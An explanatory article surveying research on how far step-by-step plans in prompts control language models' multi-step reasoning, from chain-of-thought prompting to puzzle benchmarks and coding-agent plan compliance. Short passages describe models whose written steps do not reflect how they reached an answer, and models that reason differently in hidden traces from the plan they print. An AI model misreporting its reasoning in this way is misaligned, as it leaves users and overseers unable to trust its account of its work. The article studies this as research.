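# Explicit plans in prompts and the model's own way of reasoning: how far step-by-step instructions control multi-step answers

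## What a plan in a prompt asks of a model

Prompts for large language models often specify a method as well as a task. They may list the steps to take or set rules for the steps, such as writing them as a numbered list, keeping each one small, or finishing with a particular one. A plan is an ordered set of steps for reaching an answer, whether a person or a model writes it. A prompt-specified procedure is a plan or a set of planning rules stated in the prompt. Decomposition is splitting a problem into smaller problems and combining their answers. Many current models have learned their own way of decomposing problems during training, and a prompt-specified procedure may conflict with it.

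### Text, one token at a time

A language model produces text in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns every possible next token wᵢ a probability given the text so far, written P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎). The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The prompt is the text that starts this process. Developers usually begin it with a system prompt, which sets the model's role and general rules, and the user's words follow.

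A plan in a prompt changes only the context on which the next tokens depend, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Nothing in the process of generating tokens checks that step 2 came after step 1. Models are likely to follow instructions because of instruction tuning, which is further training on examples of instructions paired with suitable responses.

The loop may also explain why intermediate steps can help. Everything the model writes is added to the context, so once it has written "96 pens", later tokens can depend on that result. A model that answers immediately has to get from the question to the answer without any written intermediate results.

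### Prompted decomposition, 2022 to 2023

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) turned this into a technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked problems in the prompt, each with its reasoning before the answer, and the model imitated the pattern on a new problem. This more than doubled the solve rate of the largest GPT and PaLM models then available on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems. Small models did not improve, and the reasoning they wrote was fluent but illogical.

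Wei and colleagues also tested why the reasoning steps helped. A row of dots before the answer didn't improve results, so the benefit didn't come only from extra computation. Reasoning placed after the answer scored about the same as no reasoning, so the examples weren't merely helping the model recall relevant knowledge. Both the content of the steps and their position before the answer therefore mattered.

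Chain-of-thought prompting did poorly on problems longer than the worked examples. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) addresses this by splitting the work into two stages. The model first lists easier subproblems. The software then poses them one at a time, each with the earlier answers attached, and ends with the original question. One test was to join the last letters of a list of words ("think, machine" gives "ke"). On lists of twelve words, least-to-most prompting scored 74.0%, against 31.8% for chain-of-thought. On the GSM8K maths problems, the overall gain was slight, 62.4% against 60.9%. It came mostly from problems needing five or more steps (45.2% against 39.1%), and on two-step problems the method did a little worse. Zhou and colleagues' explanation for the difference is roughly that word lists are trivial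 to split, while maths problems often aren't.

Both methods need worked examples, whereas *Plan-and-Solve Prompting* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses only an instruction. It replaces the stock phrase "Let's think step by step" with "Let's first understand the problem and devise a plan to solve the problem ..." With this change, a GPT-3 model's average accuracy on six maths datasets rose from 70.4% to 72.9%. A longer version, which added instructions to extract the relevant variables and calculate intermediate results, reached 76.7%.

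*Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, on the teaching site Learn Prompting, gives an example of an error that a plan can prevent. In a class of 20, 20% of students take contemporary dance, 25% of the remainder take jazz, and everyone else takes hip-hop. When prompted to "think step by step", the model took the 25% from the whole class and answered that 55% take hip-hop. With the plan-and-solve prompt, it counted students, found 12 left, and correctly answered 60%.

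The gain from planning itself is small, though, and more of the total improvement came with the added detail. Detail could also hurt. A variant that told the model to extract the variables first and then solve the problem step by step scored 50.5% on GSM8K, against 56.4% for "Let's think step by step." Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any instruction to plan, but that can't be the whole reason, since "Let's think step by step" has no such instruction either. When they sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K problems, the longer prompt had cut missing steps from 12 to 7, but misreadings of the question stayed at 27.

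### Models that reason without prompting

The models in these experiments wrote out their steps when prompted to. A reasoning model does so by default because its training, usually by reinforcement learning, leads it to produce a long reasoning trace before the answer. DeepSeek published one such training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from rewards computed by simple rules, which checked whether the final answer was correct and whether the output kept to the required format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). That training used no human-written reasoning. It reinforced whatever ways of splitting a problem tended to end in correct answers, so the model learned a decomposition that nobody had specified.

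R1-Zero's reasoning traces were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore started training the full R1 on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, and then rewarded it for keeping to one language. The final model's traces look orderly partly because DeepSeek trained for that separately.

Users often can't see the reasoning trace. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Reasoning models*, a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and OpenAI withholds the raw text but offers a summary. Prescribed steps can appear in both the hidden trace and the visible answer, but users can check only the answer. A model can list five steps in the required order even if it reasoned differently in the trace.

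Developers of reasoning models now discourage detailed scripts. OpenAI recommends a clear goal and firm constraints "without prescribing every intermediate step". According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written plan, but it recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. Neither page gives measurements for this advice, though it is consistent with evidence that prompting for reasoning helps less in models that already reason. The advice also doesn't address the many uses in which somebody needs the process itself, for an audit or because other software depends on it.

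### A planner prompt and its three rules

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications on language models, soon turned plan-and-solve into software. LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute Agents*, the announcement, describes a planner, which is a language model that writes a list of steps, and an executor, which works through them one at a time and can use tools such as web search. The planner's system prompt appears in full in LangChain's *load_chat_planner*. It opens with the first sentence of the plan-and-solve instruction, word for word, and closes by asking for a marker that tells the software where the plan ends. In between it sets three rules:

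- The output must be a header followed by "a numbered list of steps".
- The plan must have "the minimum number of steps" that will get the job done accurately.
- If the task is a question, the plan should nearly always finish by telling the executor to "respond to the users original question" in light of the earlier steps.

The plan has to be a numbered list because LangChain's code splits the planner's output wherever a new line starts with a number and a full stop, and discards whatever comes before the first number. A good plan written as a paragraph would yield no steps. A rule like this is a format constraint, which fixes the form of the output but not its content. The last-step rule suits the executor, which handles one step at a time and could otherwise finish on an intermediate result.

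Planner prompts differ more on the size of steps. PromptHub's *GeniA Agent System Message*, the planner prompt of an open-source agent, calls for "simple atomic steps" in a numbered list. An atomic step is meant to contain one operation or one question that cannot usefully be split further. This can conflict with keeping the plan short, because the shortest plan merges operations. A later planner prompt, in LangChain's *Plan-and-Execute*, requires both "individual tasks" and no "superfluous steps", so the model has to balance the two. It also keeps a version of the last-step rule, under which the result of the final step should be the final answer.

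In a sample run in LangChain's example notebook, *plan and execute.ipynb*, the model followed some of these rules but not all. The task was to find the age of an actor's girlfriend and raise it to the power 0.43. The model's plan was a clean list that ended with the required step, but the step before it, "Output the result", added nothing, so the plan was not minimal. One run can't show how common this is. LangChain described the improvements it expected from the design as "largely theoretical, or at the very least not benchmarked".

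The surrounding program matters as much as the wording of the prompt. The planner prompt is only a request for a certain kind of plan. The executor loop enforces the plan in software by passing each step to a model in order, regardless of what the model would have done on its own.

### One problem under each rule

A shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens and sells the pens at 3 for £2. How much do the pens bring in? The outputs below are made-up examples, and each rule is shown on its own so that its effect is visible.

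| Rule in the prompt | A possible output |
| --- | --- |
| None | Twelve boxes of 8 make 96 pens. That is 32 lots of 3, and 32 × £2 = £64. |
| Output only a numbered list of steps | 1. Find the total number of pens. 2. Work out what they bring in at 3 for £2. |
| Make each step atomic | 1. Multiply 12 by 8 to get the number of pens. 2. Divide that by 3 to get the number of lots. 3. Multiply the number of lots by £2. |
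| End with a step that answers the original question | 1. Find the total number of pens. 2. Work out what they bring in at 3 for £2. 3. Given these steps, state how much money the pens bring in. |

Only the free answer contains £64. The other rows are plans, and a person, a program or a further call to the model still has to carry them out. (A reasoning model might well have reached 64 in its hidden trace before it printed the list.)

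"Work out what they bring in" can be done by counting lots of three or by finding the price of one pen, and the atomic plan specifies which method to use before any arithmetic. The required last step is redundant here because step 2 already gives the takings. It would be useful if the question were whether the takings cover a £60 bill, since the earlier steps would give a sum of money, but the user would want a yes or no.

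In every row but the top one, the user supplies a rule and the model writes the steps. The user could instead supply the steps, such as "multiply 12 by 8, divide by 3, multiply by £2", and leave the model only to carry them out. Zhou and colleagues found that almost every GSM8K problem their method failed on became solvable once a person wrote the decomposition by hand. They add that whoever can split a problem correctly has in effect already solved it. A correct answer reached with the user's steps is therefore mainly evidence that the model can execute a plan. When the model writes the steps, a wrong answer can come from a bad plan or from mistakes in carrying out a good one, and the final answer alone doesn't show which.

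### Three questions about one answer

Plan compliance is the degree to which a model follows the prescribed steps, both in which steps it takes and in their order. Accuracy scores measure quality, meaning whether the plan improved the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written steps actually produced the answer.

The early papers mostly measured quality, though Wang and colleagues made one check on compliance. They sampled 100 plan-and-solve outputs and found a plan in 90 of them, which doesn't show whether the solutions followed those plans. On faithfulness, Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought a window suggesting how a model "might have arrived" at an answer, and left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question. They also read 50 chains that ended in correct answers and found that two had reached them by coincidence, so a correct answer doesn't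 guarantee sound steps.

The pens example shows that whether a model follows the plan, whether its answer is correct, and whether its written steps show how it got the answer are separate questions. Suppose the user tells the model to count the pens, find the price of one pen to the nearest penny, and multiply. One model writes 96 pens, 67p each, £64.32. It has followed the plan, but its answer is 32p too high because the plan rounds the price before multiplying. Another model ignores the plan, counts 32 lots of three at £2 each, and accurately reports that method along with the correct answer, £64. A third writes 96 pens, 67p each, total £64. It has written out every step in order and its answer is correct, but 96 times 67p is £64.32, so it can't have got £64 from the multiplication it wrote.

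In that case the arithmetic shows that the model didn't use the written steps. If the user had left the price as two-thirds of a pound, the steps would give exactly £64 whether or not the model had used them, so testing faithfulness requires more than reading the steps.

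## Carrying out a procedure that is fully spelled out

The simplest test of whether a prompt controls a model's steps is to spell out every step in the prompt. The steps are easy, and the model only has to carry them out in order. The model doesn't have to make a plan, so a wrong answer can't come from a bad one.

### A benchmark made of arithmetic steps

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, built a benchmark of this kind from basic arithmetic. A program generates each procedure. It sets the first two variables, S1 and S2, to the inputs x and y, and every later step defines a new variable by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing two earlier ones. The procedures have 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95 steps. The paper's sample has five, and with x = 6 and y = 2 it runs like this:

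| Step | Instruction | Calculation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | S1 = x, S2 = y | 6 and 2 |
| 1 | S3 = S1 + S2 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| 2 | S4 = S3 − S2 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| 3 | S5 = S4 ÷ S2 | 6 ÷ 2 = 3 |
| 4 | S6 = S5 × S3 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 5 | S7 = S6 − S4 | 24 − 6 = 18 |

The model should return S7, which is 18. No step is hard, but the model can't forget old results as it goes, since step 5 needs S4, the result of step 2. Panda and colleagues vary this demand with a look-back setting from 1 to 7, which is the number of most recent variables that a step can draw on. (Look-back 1 would leave only one variable for a step that needs two. In the example prompt, where each step uses only the latest result, the other number is always y.)

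The benchmark has 55 datasets of 1,000 examples each. Twenty-five of them use look-back 1, one for each combination of five kinds of input and five kinds of procedure. The inputs are whole numbers or decimals from different ranges, and the procedures use either a single operation throughout or a mix of all four. The other 30 datasets cover look-back 2 to 7 with mixed operations only. A short program computes each procedure's correct result, and the main score is first-answer accuracy, the share of examples in which the model's first answer matches that result to three decimal places.

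A model can score well here without following the steps. In the sample procedure, step 2 undoes step 1, and the whole procedure simplifies to x²/y, which is 36/2 = 18. The prompt forbids this kind of simplification, but the score doesn't show whether a model used it. The procedures made only of additions seem to have an even easier shortcut. The largest correct answer among them is about 9,560, roughly the result of adding a number near 100 ninety-five times, so a model could probably just compute x + 95y.

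### What happened over 95 steps

Panda and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion parameters) to Kimi-K2.5 (1.1 trillion), but no commercial frontier models. Averaged over the 15, first-answer accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. Six models lost more than 55 percentage points, including Kimi-K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Olmo-3-7B, hardly declined, but only because they were almost always wrong to begin with.

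Raising the look-back from 1 to as much as 7 lowered average accuracy on the mixed-operation procedures by another 23.85 points. The number of steps was the same, so the models probably had trouble retrieving earlier values, although a deeper look-back also changes which numbers they have to calculate with.

Some of the decline comes from the difficulty of the arithmetic. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Ninety-five multiplications can produce a number with 190 digits, and rounding to three decimal places gives no leeway on a number that size. Panda and colleagues checked whether large results explained the failures and found no consistent pattern across models. Still, a benchmark of only long additions would have been a cleaner test of whether models follow steps.

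They also looked at how the outputs went wrong:

- **Missing answers.** The share of outputs with any answer in the required tags fell by about 25 points between 5 and 95 steps. Since a missing answer counts as wrong, this could account for more than half of the 43-point fall in accuracy.
- **Too few steps.** Longer procedures led more models to write out fewer steps than the prompt prescribed. For Qwen3-4B, the share of outputs with too few steps rose by 54 points.
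- **Premature answers.** Some outputs gave an answer before any of the work. Models rarely recovered from a wrong one, and giving credit for any later correct answer barely changed the average score.

The last two are weak evidence of poor plan compliance, because the prompt requires every intermediate step but also requires the output to contain only the tagged answer. gpt-oss-120b most often answered immediately, without visible steps, and was also the most accurate model, at 60% overall. It may have carried out the procedure in its reasoning trace and then printed only the result, as instructed.

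In one printed output, Mistral-7B first answered 12, then worked through every step correctly to reach 8, the right result, and then answered 12 again. The steps didn't produce its final answer, so grading them alone would miss the error.

### How small errors compound

Long procedures are risky even for a model that is good at each step. Suppose a model gets any given step right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the others, and a single mistake spoils the result. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and each further step multiplies it by p again. For n steps:

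P(all n steps correct) = pⁿ

At a per-step accuracy of p = 0.99, a model completes 5 steps 95% of the time and 95 steps 38% of the time. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for task length: the success rate drops to s after ln(s)/ln(p) steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so raising per-step accuracy by less than one percentage point makes the feasible task ten times longer.

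No single per-step accuracy p fits the results of Panda and colleagues. They measured 63% accuracy at 5 steps, which requires p ≈ 0.912. With that p, accuracy at 95 steps would be about 0.02%, but they measured 20%. Fitting p to the 95-step result instead gives p ≈ 0.983, which would put accuracy at 5 steps at 92%.

These figures are still consistent with the formula, because they are averages over very different models. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 80%. At 5 steps they score 95% and 33%, for an average of 64%. At 95 steps they score 38% and practically zero, for an average of 19%. Each model follows the formula exactly, but no single p fits their averages, which are close to the observed figures. Once the weaker model's score is near zero, it can barely fall further, so the average falls more slowly.

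The observed spread was just as wide, with overall accuracy ranging from 1.5% to 60%. The average also mixes easy procedures with hard ones and counts missing answers, which can occur without a failed step. Testing the formula would require one model's accuracy curve on one kind of procedure.

### The Tower of Hanoi with the algorithm in the prompt

The best-known test of a prescribed procedure uses the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

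Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but collapsed to near zero on larger ones, at around eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi.

Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution to the prompt as pseudocode. The method for moving n disks is to move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to its destination, and move the n − 1 back on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. Accuracy didn't improve, and it collapsed at roughly the same number of disks as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping, a puzzle that involves swapping two rows of coloured pieces. They found this striking because carrying out a known solution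 should take much less computation than discovering one, and they concluded that the models are limited in following logical steps.

The wording of the prompt weakens that conclusion. It tells the model that it "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad", so using the algorithm was optional, and Shojaee and colleagues don't report how often the models used it. The Tower of Hanoi is also so well known that the models probably knew the algorithm already, in which case adding it to the prompt would change little.

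Shojaee and colleagues answer this last objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, which is less familiar. But the pseudocode for that puzzle is a search procedure that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution. Neither prompt spells out the individual moves the way the arithmetic benchmark spells out its steps.

The share of puzzles solved can fall sharply even if the model's error rate per move stays constant, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine.

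Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, extended this kind of test to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2. They again found high accuracy on easy versions and sharp drops, often of more than 50%, past a threshold that depended on the puzzle. They take a sharp drop as a sign of brittle pattern matching, because they argue that real algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually. However, they also apply the pⁿ formula to the Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp drop. If reliable but imperfect execution also produces a sharp drop, then the drop can't be used to distinguish it from pattern matching.

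Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. This is harder to reconcile with a constant error rate. If every move carried the same risk, the number of disks shouldn't affect how far the model gets before its first error.

### Output limits, programs and replications

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the experiment had mostly measured whether models would type out very long lists. In an informal replication posted on Twitter, a model broke off its answer, writing "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". The grading program would count that as a failure to solve the puzzle.

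Hard limits on output length can't fully explain the failures. By Lawsen's own calculation, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks at about 10 tokens per move, but most models failed before nine. An earlier draft put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models rewrote the full list of moves at each stage of their reasoning. After commenters pointed out that they don't, Lawsen argued instead that models stop well before they reach the limit.

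Lawsen also changed the task by asking for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

Such a program is good evidence that the models know the procedure, but not that they can carry it out, because the computer running the program makes the moves. Asking for a program is the better prompt for a user who only wants the solution, but it doesn't show whether a model will follow a long list of instructions itself.

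In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues responded that the models made illegal or wrong moves long before length became a problem. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. A model that simply stops early would leave a correct but incomplete list, whereas these lists contained errors. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, so it always picked the most likely token. Its accuracy then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so unlucky sampling wasn't the main cause either.

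They did concede one of Lawsen's points, about a different puzzle. Some of their River Crossing problems had no solution, and they removed them.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. Each output was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving pieces back and forth without making progress. Output length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures. This doesn't rule out compounding errors, since the model still had to get all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle right.

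Another possibility is that models lose track of where the disks are. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had software keep track for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1. The models made one move at a time, and the software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each move. Both models collapsed at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution, and they tended to get stuck in loops, repeating the same moves whenever they returned to a position. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. Still, if losing track of the disks had been the main problem, the software should have helped.

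### Knowing the plan and executing it

Much of this dispute comes from using one task to test both working out what to do and doing it many times without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues test only the second ability, using a task that requires no planning and no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common words whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

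They first tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far.

The error rate therefore rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation history. When they corrected every earlier total, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. When they inserted wrong totals instead, accuracy fell further, and it fell more as they added more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and it violates the assumption behind pⁿ that steps are independent.

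Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but models that reasoned before answering weren't affected by it. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could carry out in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed to complete four steps. Its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, completed over 100, while Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

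So the 20% accuracy that Panda and colleagues found at 95 steps is weak evidence about the best models. GPT-5 completed more than twenty times as many steps, though each step only required adding a two-digit number to a total, which is much easier than dividing long decimals.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, returned to the Tower of Hanoi with a better procedure, in which a rule determines every move. The position of the last 1 in the binary form of n, counting from the right, gives the disk to move at move n. Move 4 is 100 in binary, so the third disk moves. The rule needs no recursion or search, and they labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 still became unreliable as the number of moves grew.

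Raju and Netrapalli also found that independent errors fit their data poorly. In their account, a model's attention mechanism, the part that determines how much each earlier token counts, is always slightly off. These small deviations are correlated and build up over a long task, and the output goes wrong only once their sum crosses a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable parameters, one for the level of noise and one, q, for the number of wrong tokens that could plausibly replace the right one. When q = 2 it reduces to

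accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where c is the length of the task and r is the noise level. The table compares this with pⁿ when both are set to give 50% at 100 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors (pⁿ) | Accumulating noise (q = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Under the second formula, a model looks flawless on short procedures and then deteriorates quickly as they get longer, so a successful trial run with 25 steps would be poor evidence that the model can handle 200. The formula fitted most of Raju and Netrapalli's eight tasks well, which they see as evidence that the models fail through accumulated noise and not through a collapse of reasoning. But a good fit doesn't prove the mechanism, and they derive the formula from several simplifying assumptions.

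The formula failed completely on only one task, which was adding long numbers. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could use any method, its errors followed no regular pattern, and Raju and Netrapalli suspected that it was switching methods depending on the length of the numbers. They then prescribed a digit-by-digit procedure, avoiding the word "addition" so as not to trigger a learned method, and the errors fit the formula. They didn't check the individual steps, but the prompt does seem to have changed how the model worked.

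A prescribed procedure can also improve the answer. For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each number as a polynomial (7,869 becomes 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9), multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. Flash was more accurate with this procedure than either Flash or the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was with a plain prompt. Raju and Netrapalli designed the procedure to improve accuracy by labeling each digit with its place, which makes it harder to mix up with the others.

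Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a further departure from pⁿ in newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at a low reasoning setting. They gave the models the optimal strategy for Checker Jumping, not just a search procedure, and sampled each step many times. Most steps had an error rate near zero, but the models got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. When steps differ in reliability, the chance of completing them all is p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, so if a single step has a 30% success rate, the whole procedure succeeds at most 30% of the time.

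The hard steps differed from model to model and had little to do with strategy. In Checker Jumping, the models mostly chose the right move but then wrote down the new board incorrectly. When a long row of identical pieces changed, o4-mini tended to leave out a red piece, while GPT-5.2 tended to add a blue one.

In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disk has its own number, o4-mini's error rate never exceeded 8% on any step with up to 12 disks. Because these errors are infrequent and evenly spread, giving each move to a separate call and taking a vote works well there. On Checker Jumping, however, the votes tend to go to the same wrong board. Pushkin and Abbé suggest that numbering the pieces or the positions might remove many of the errors, but they haven't tested this.

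## Following a prescribed workflow through a long task

Many practical tasks, unlike the puzzles and sums above, require the model to find information that isn't in the prompt, so developers run it as an agent. An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a file viewer, a code editor or a web browser. On each turn, the model writes some reasoning and chooses an action, then the software carries out the action and adds the result to the context for the next turn. Researchers call this loop ReAct, for reasoning and acting, and the record of one run a trajectory.

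Developers often put a plan for the whole job in the agent's system prompt. If the software runs any valid action the model chooses and doesn't track which step the model has reached, the plan is only advice. The plan also becomes a smaller part of the context as the task goes on. After 40 turns, the model's next action depends on a few lines of instructions and a long history of file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning.

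### A plan for fixing bugs

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely agents keep to such a plan. Most of the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues (problem reports) from Python projects on GitHub. Given an issue and the project's code, the agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. The research group Epoch AI rates the benchmark's contamination risk as high, meaning that models may have seen the issues and their fixes in training.

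The agent software, SWE-agent, comes with a standard plan of four phases:

1. Navigate: find and read the relevant files.
2. Reproduce: write a new test that fails because of the bug.
3. Patch: edit the code to fix the bug.
4. Validate: run the reproduction test and write further tests to check the patch.

Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model, under eight plan settings. Three were the standard plan, no plan, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. The other five each made one change to the standard plan: dropping reproduction, dropping validation, adding runs of the project's existing tests, adding a closing summary, or moving reproduction after the patch. The study covers 21,120 trajectories, which matches ten runs of each model on each of 528 issues (one per setting, plus two extra runs with the standard plan).

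A program assigned each action to a phase. It counted reading files as navigation, editing the application's code as patching, and writing or running a new test as reproduction before the first edit and validation after it. Running the project's existing tests is not part of the standard plan. Two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with the program's.

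### Scoring a trajectory

Liu and colleagues compute plan compliance from three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Phase compliance is the share of the plan's phases that occur at least once.
- Order compliance uses the point at which each phase first occurs. It is the largest number of phases whose first occurrences are in the prescribed order, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Phase fidelity falls when the agent does things the plan doesn't include. It is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the trajectory taken together.

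The overall score is their geometric mean:

compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

One of their trajectories includes all four phases, so its phase compliance is 1, but one phase is out of order. The agent spent its first four steps writing tests, first looked at the code at step 5, patched it at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. In the plan's order, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing sequence, 1, 8, 10, covers three of the four phases, so order compliance is 3/4. If no action fell outside the plan, phase fidelity is 1, and the overall score is 0.75^(1/3) ≈ 0.91.

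The same formula gives these scores for two other simple cases:

| Trajectory | Phase compliance | Order compliance | Phase fidelity | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four phases, but navigation late | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| All four in order, plus runs of existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Navigation and patch only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

The agent with late navigation still scored 0.91, even though it had to keep rewriting its test and never fixed the bug. Running the project's existing tests is good practice, but it lowers the score almost as much as late navigation does. Skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one because it reduces both phase and order compliance. The scores also ignore quality, so a useless reproduction test counts as much as a good one.

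### With the standard plan and without it

The models deviated from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small went through the phases in order but also did a lot outside the plan, including running existing tests. GPT-5 mini also ran existing tests and often skipped reproduction. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan (phase fidelity 0.99), but it frequently left out phases or took them in the wrong order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance.

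When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, the agent received only the issue and an instruction to make the required changes. Devstral-small still mostly navigated the code, reproduced the issue, patched it and validated the patch. GPT-5 mini kept to much of the same workflow but often skipped reproduction. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigation to patching. Each model has therefore learned its own way of breaking bug fixing into steps, and Devstral-small's nearly matches the standard plan. Its high compliance is weak evidence that it follows instructions, since it would have done much the same without them.

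All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, whose own workflows resemble the plan. It was much larger for the DeepSeek models, especially R1, even though these were the models that complied poorly when they had the plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can guide an agent's reasoning even if the agent doesn't carry it out properly. Without the plan, the DeepSeek models' trajectories were shorter and they tended to settle on a patch too early.

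Each model also failed with the plan on 11 to 34 issues that it solved without it, although most of these differences came from chance. Liu and colleagues read the remaining trajectories and found a common pattern. The plan told the model to reproduce the bug, but the model wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing its patch to satisfy it. Without the plan, the model skipped the test and wrote the correct patch. Liu and colleagues point out that the model might have remembered the fix from training, in which case following the plan kept it from using that memory.

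### Why a poor plan did worse than none

Dropping reproduction from the plan notably lowered the success of GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. The trajectories show that both models wrote reproduction tests less often under the shortened plan than with no plan, which may explain the drop. Without a plan, a model uses the steps it learned in training, which for these two include at least some reproduction. With a three-phase plan, a model seems to treat the missing phase as one to skip. The prompt therefore did control the models' steps here, but it made their answers worse.

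The DeepSeek results are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 also solved fewer issues without the reproduction phase. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse, but in 349 cases it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, and repeated errors of this kind ended the run. There were 413 such failures even when the plan added a closing summary, which comes after the repair work. R1's sensitivity to prompt changes is a problem for anyone using it, but it isn't evidence about which plans are good. Dropping validation was an exception to the general claim, because it hardly affected DeepSeek-V3, which tends to skip that phase anyway.

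The extra step of running the existing tests, once before navigation and again after validation, is good engineering practice, but it can hurt a model that isn't used to it. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran these tests without instructions, and their success barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 didn't run them on its own, and it solved noticeably fewer issues with the longer plan. Liu and colleagues think the tests' long outputs drew the model into fixing the test environment instead of looking for the bug.

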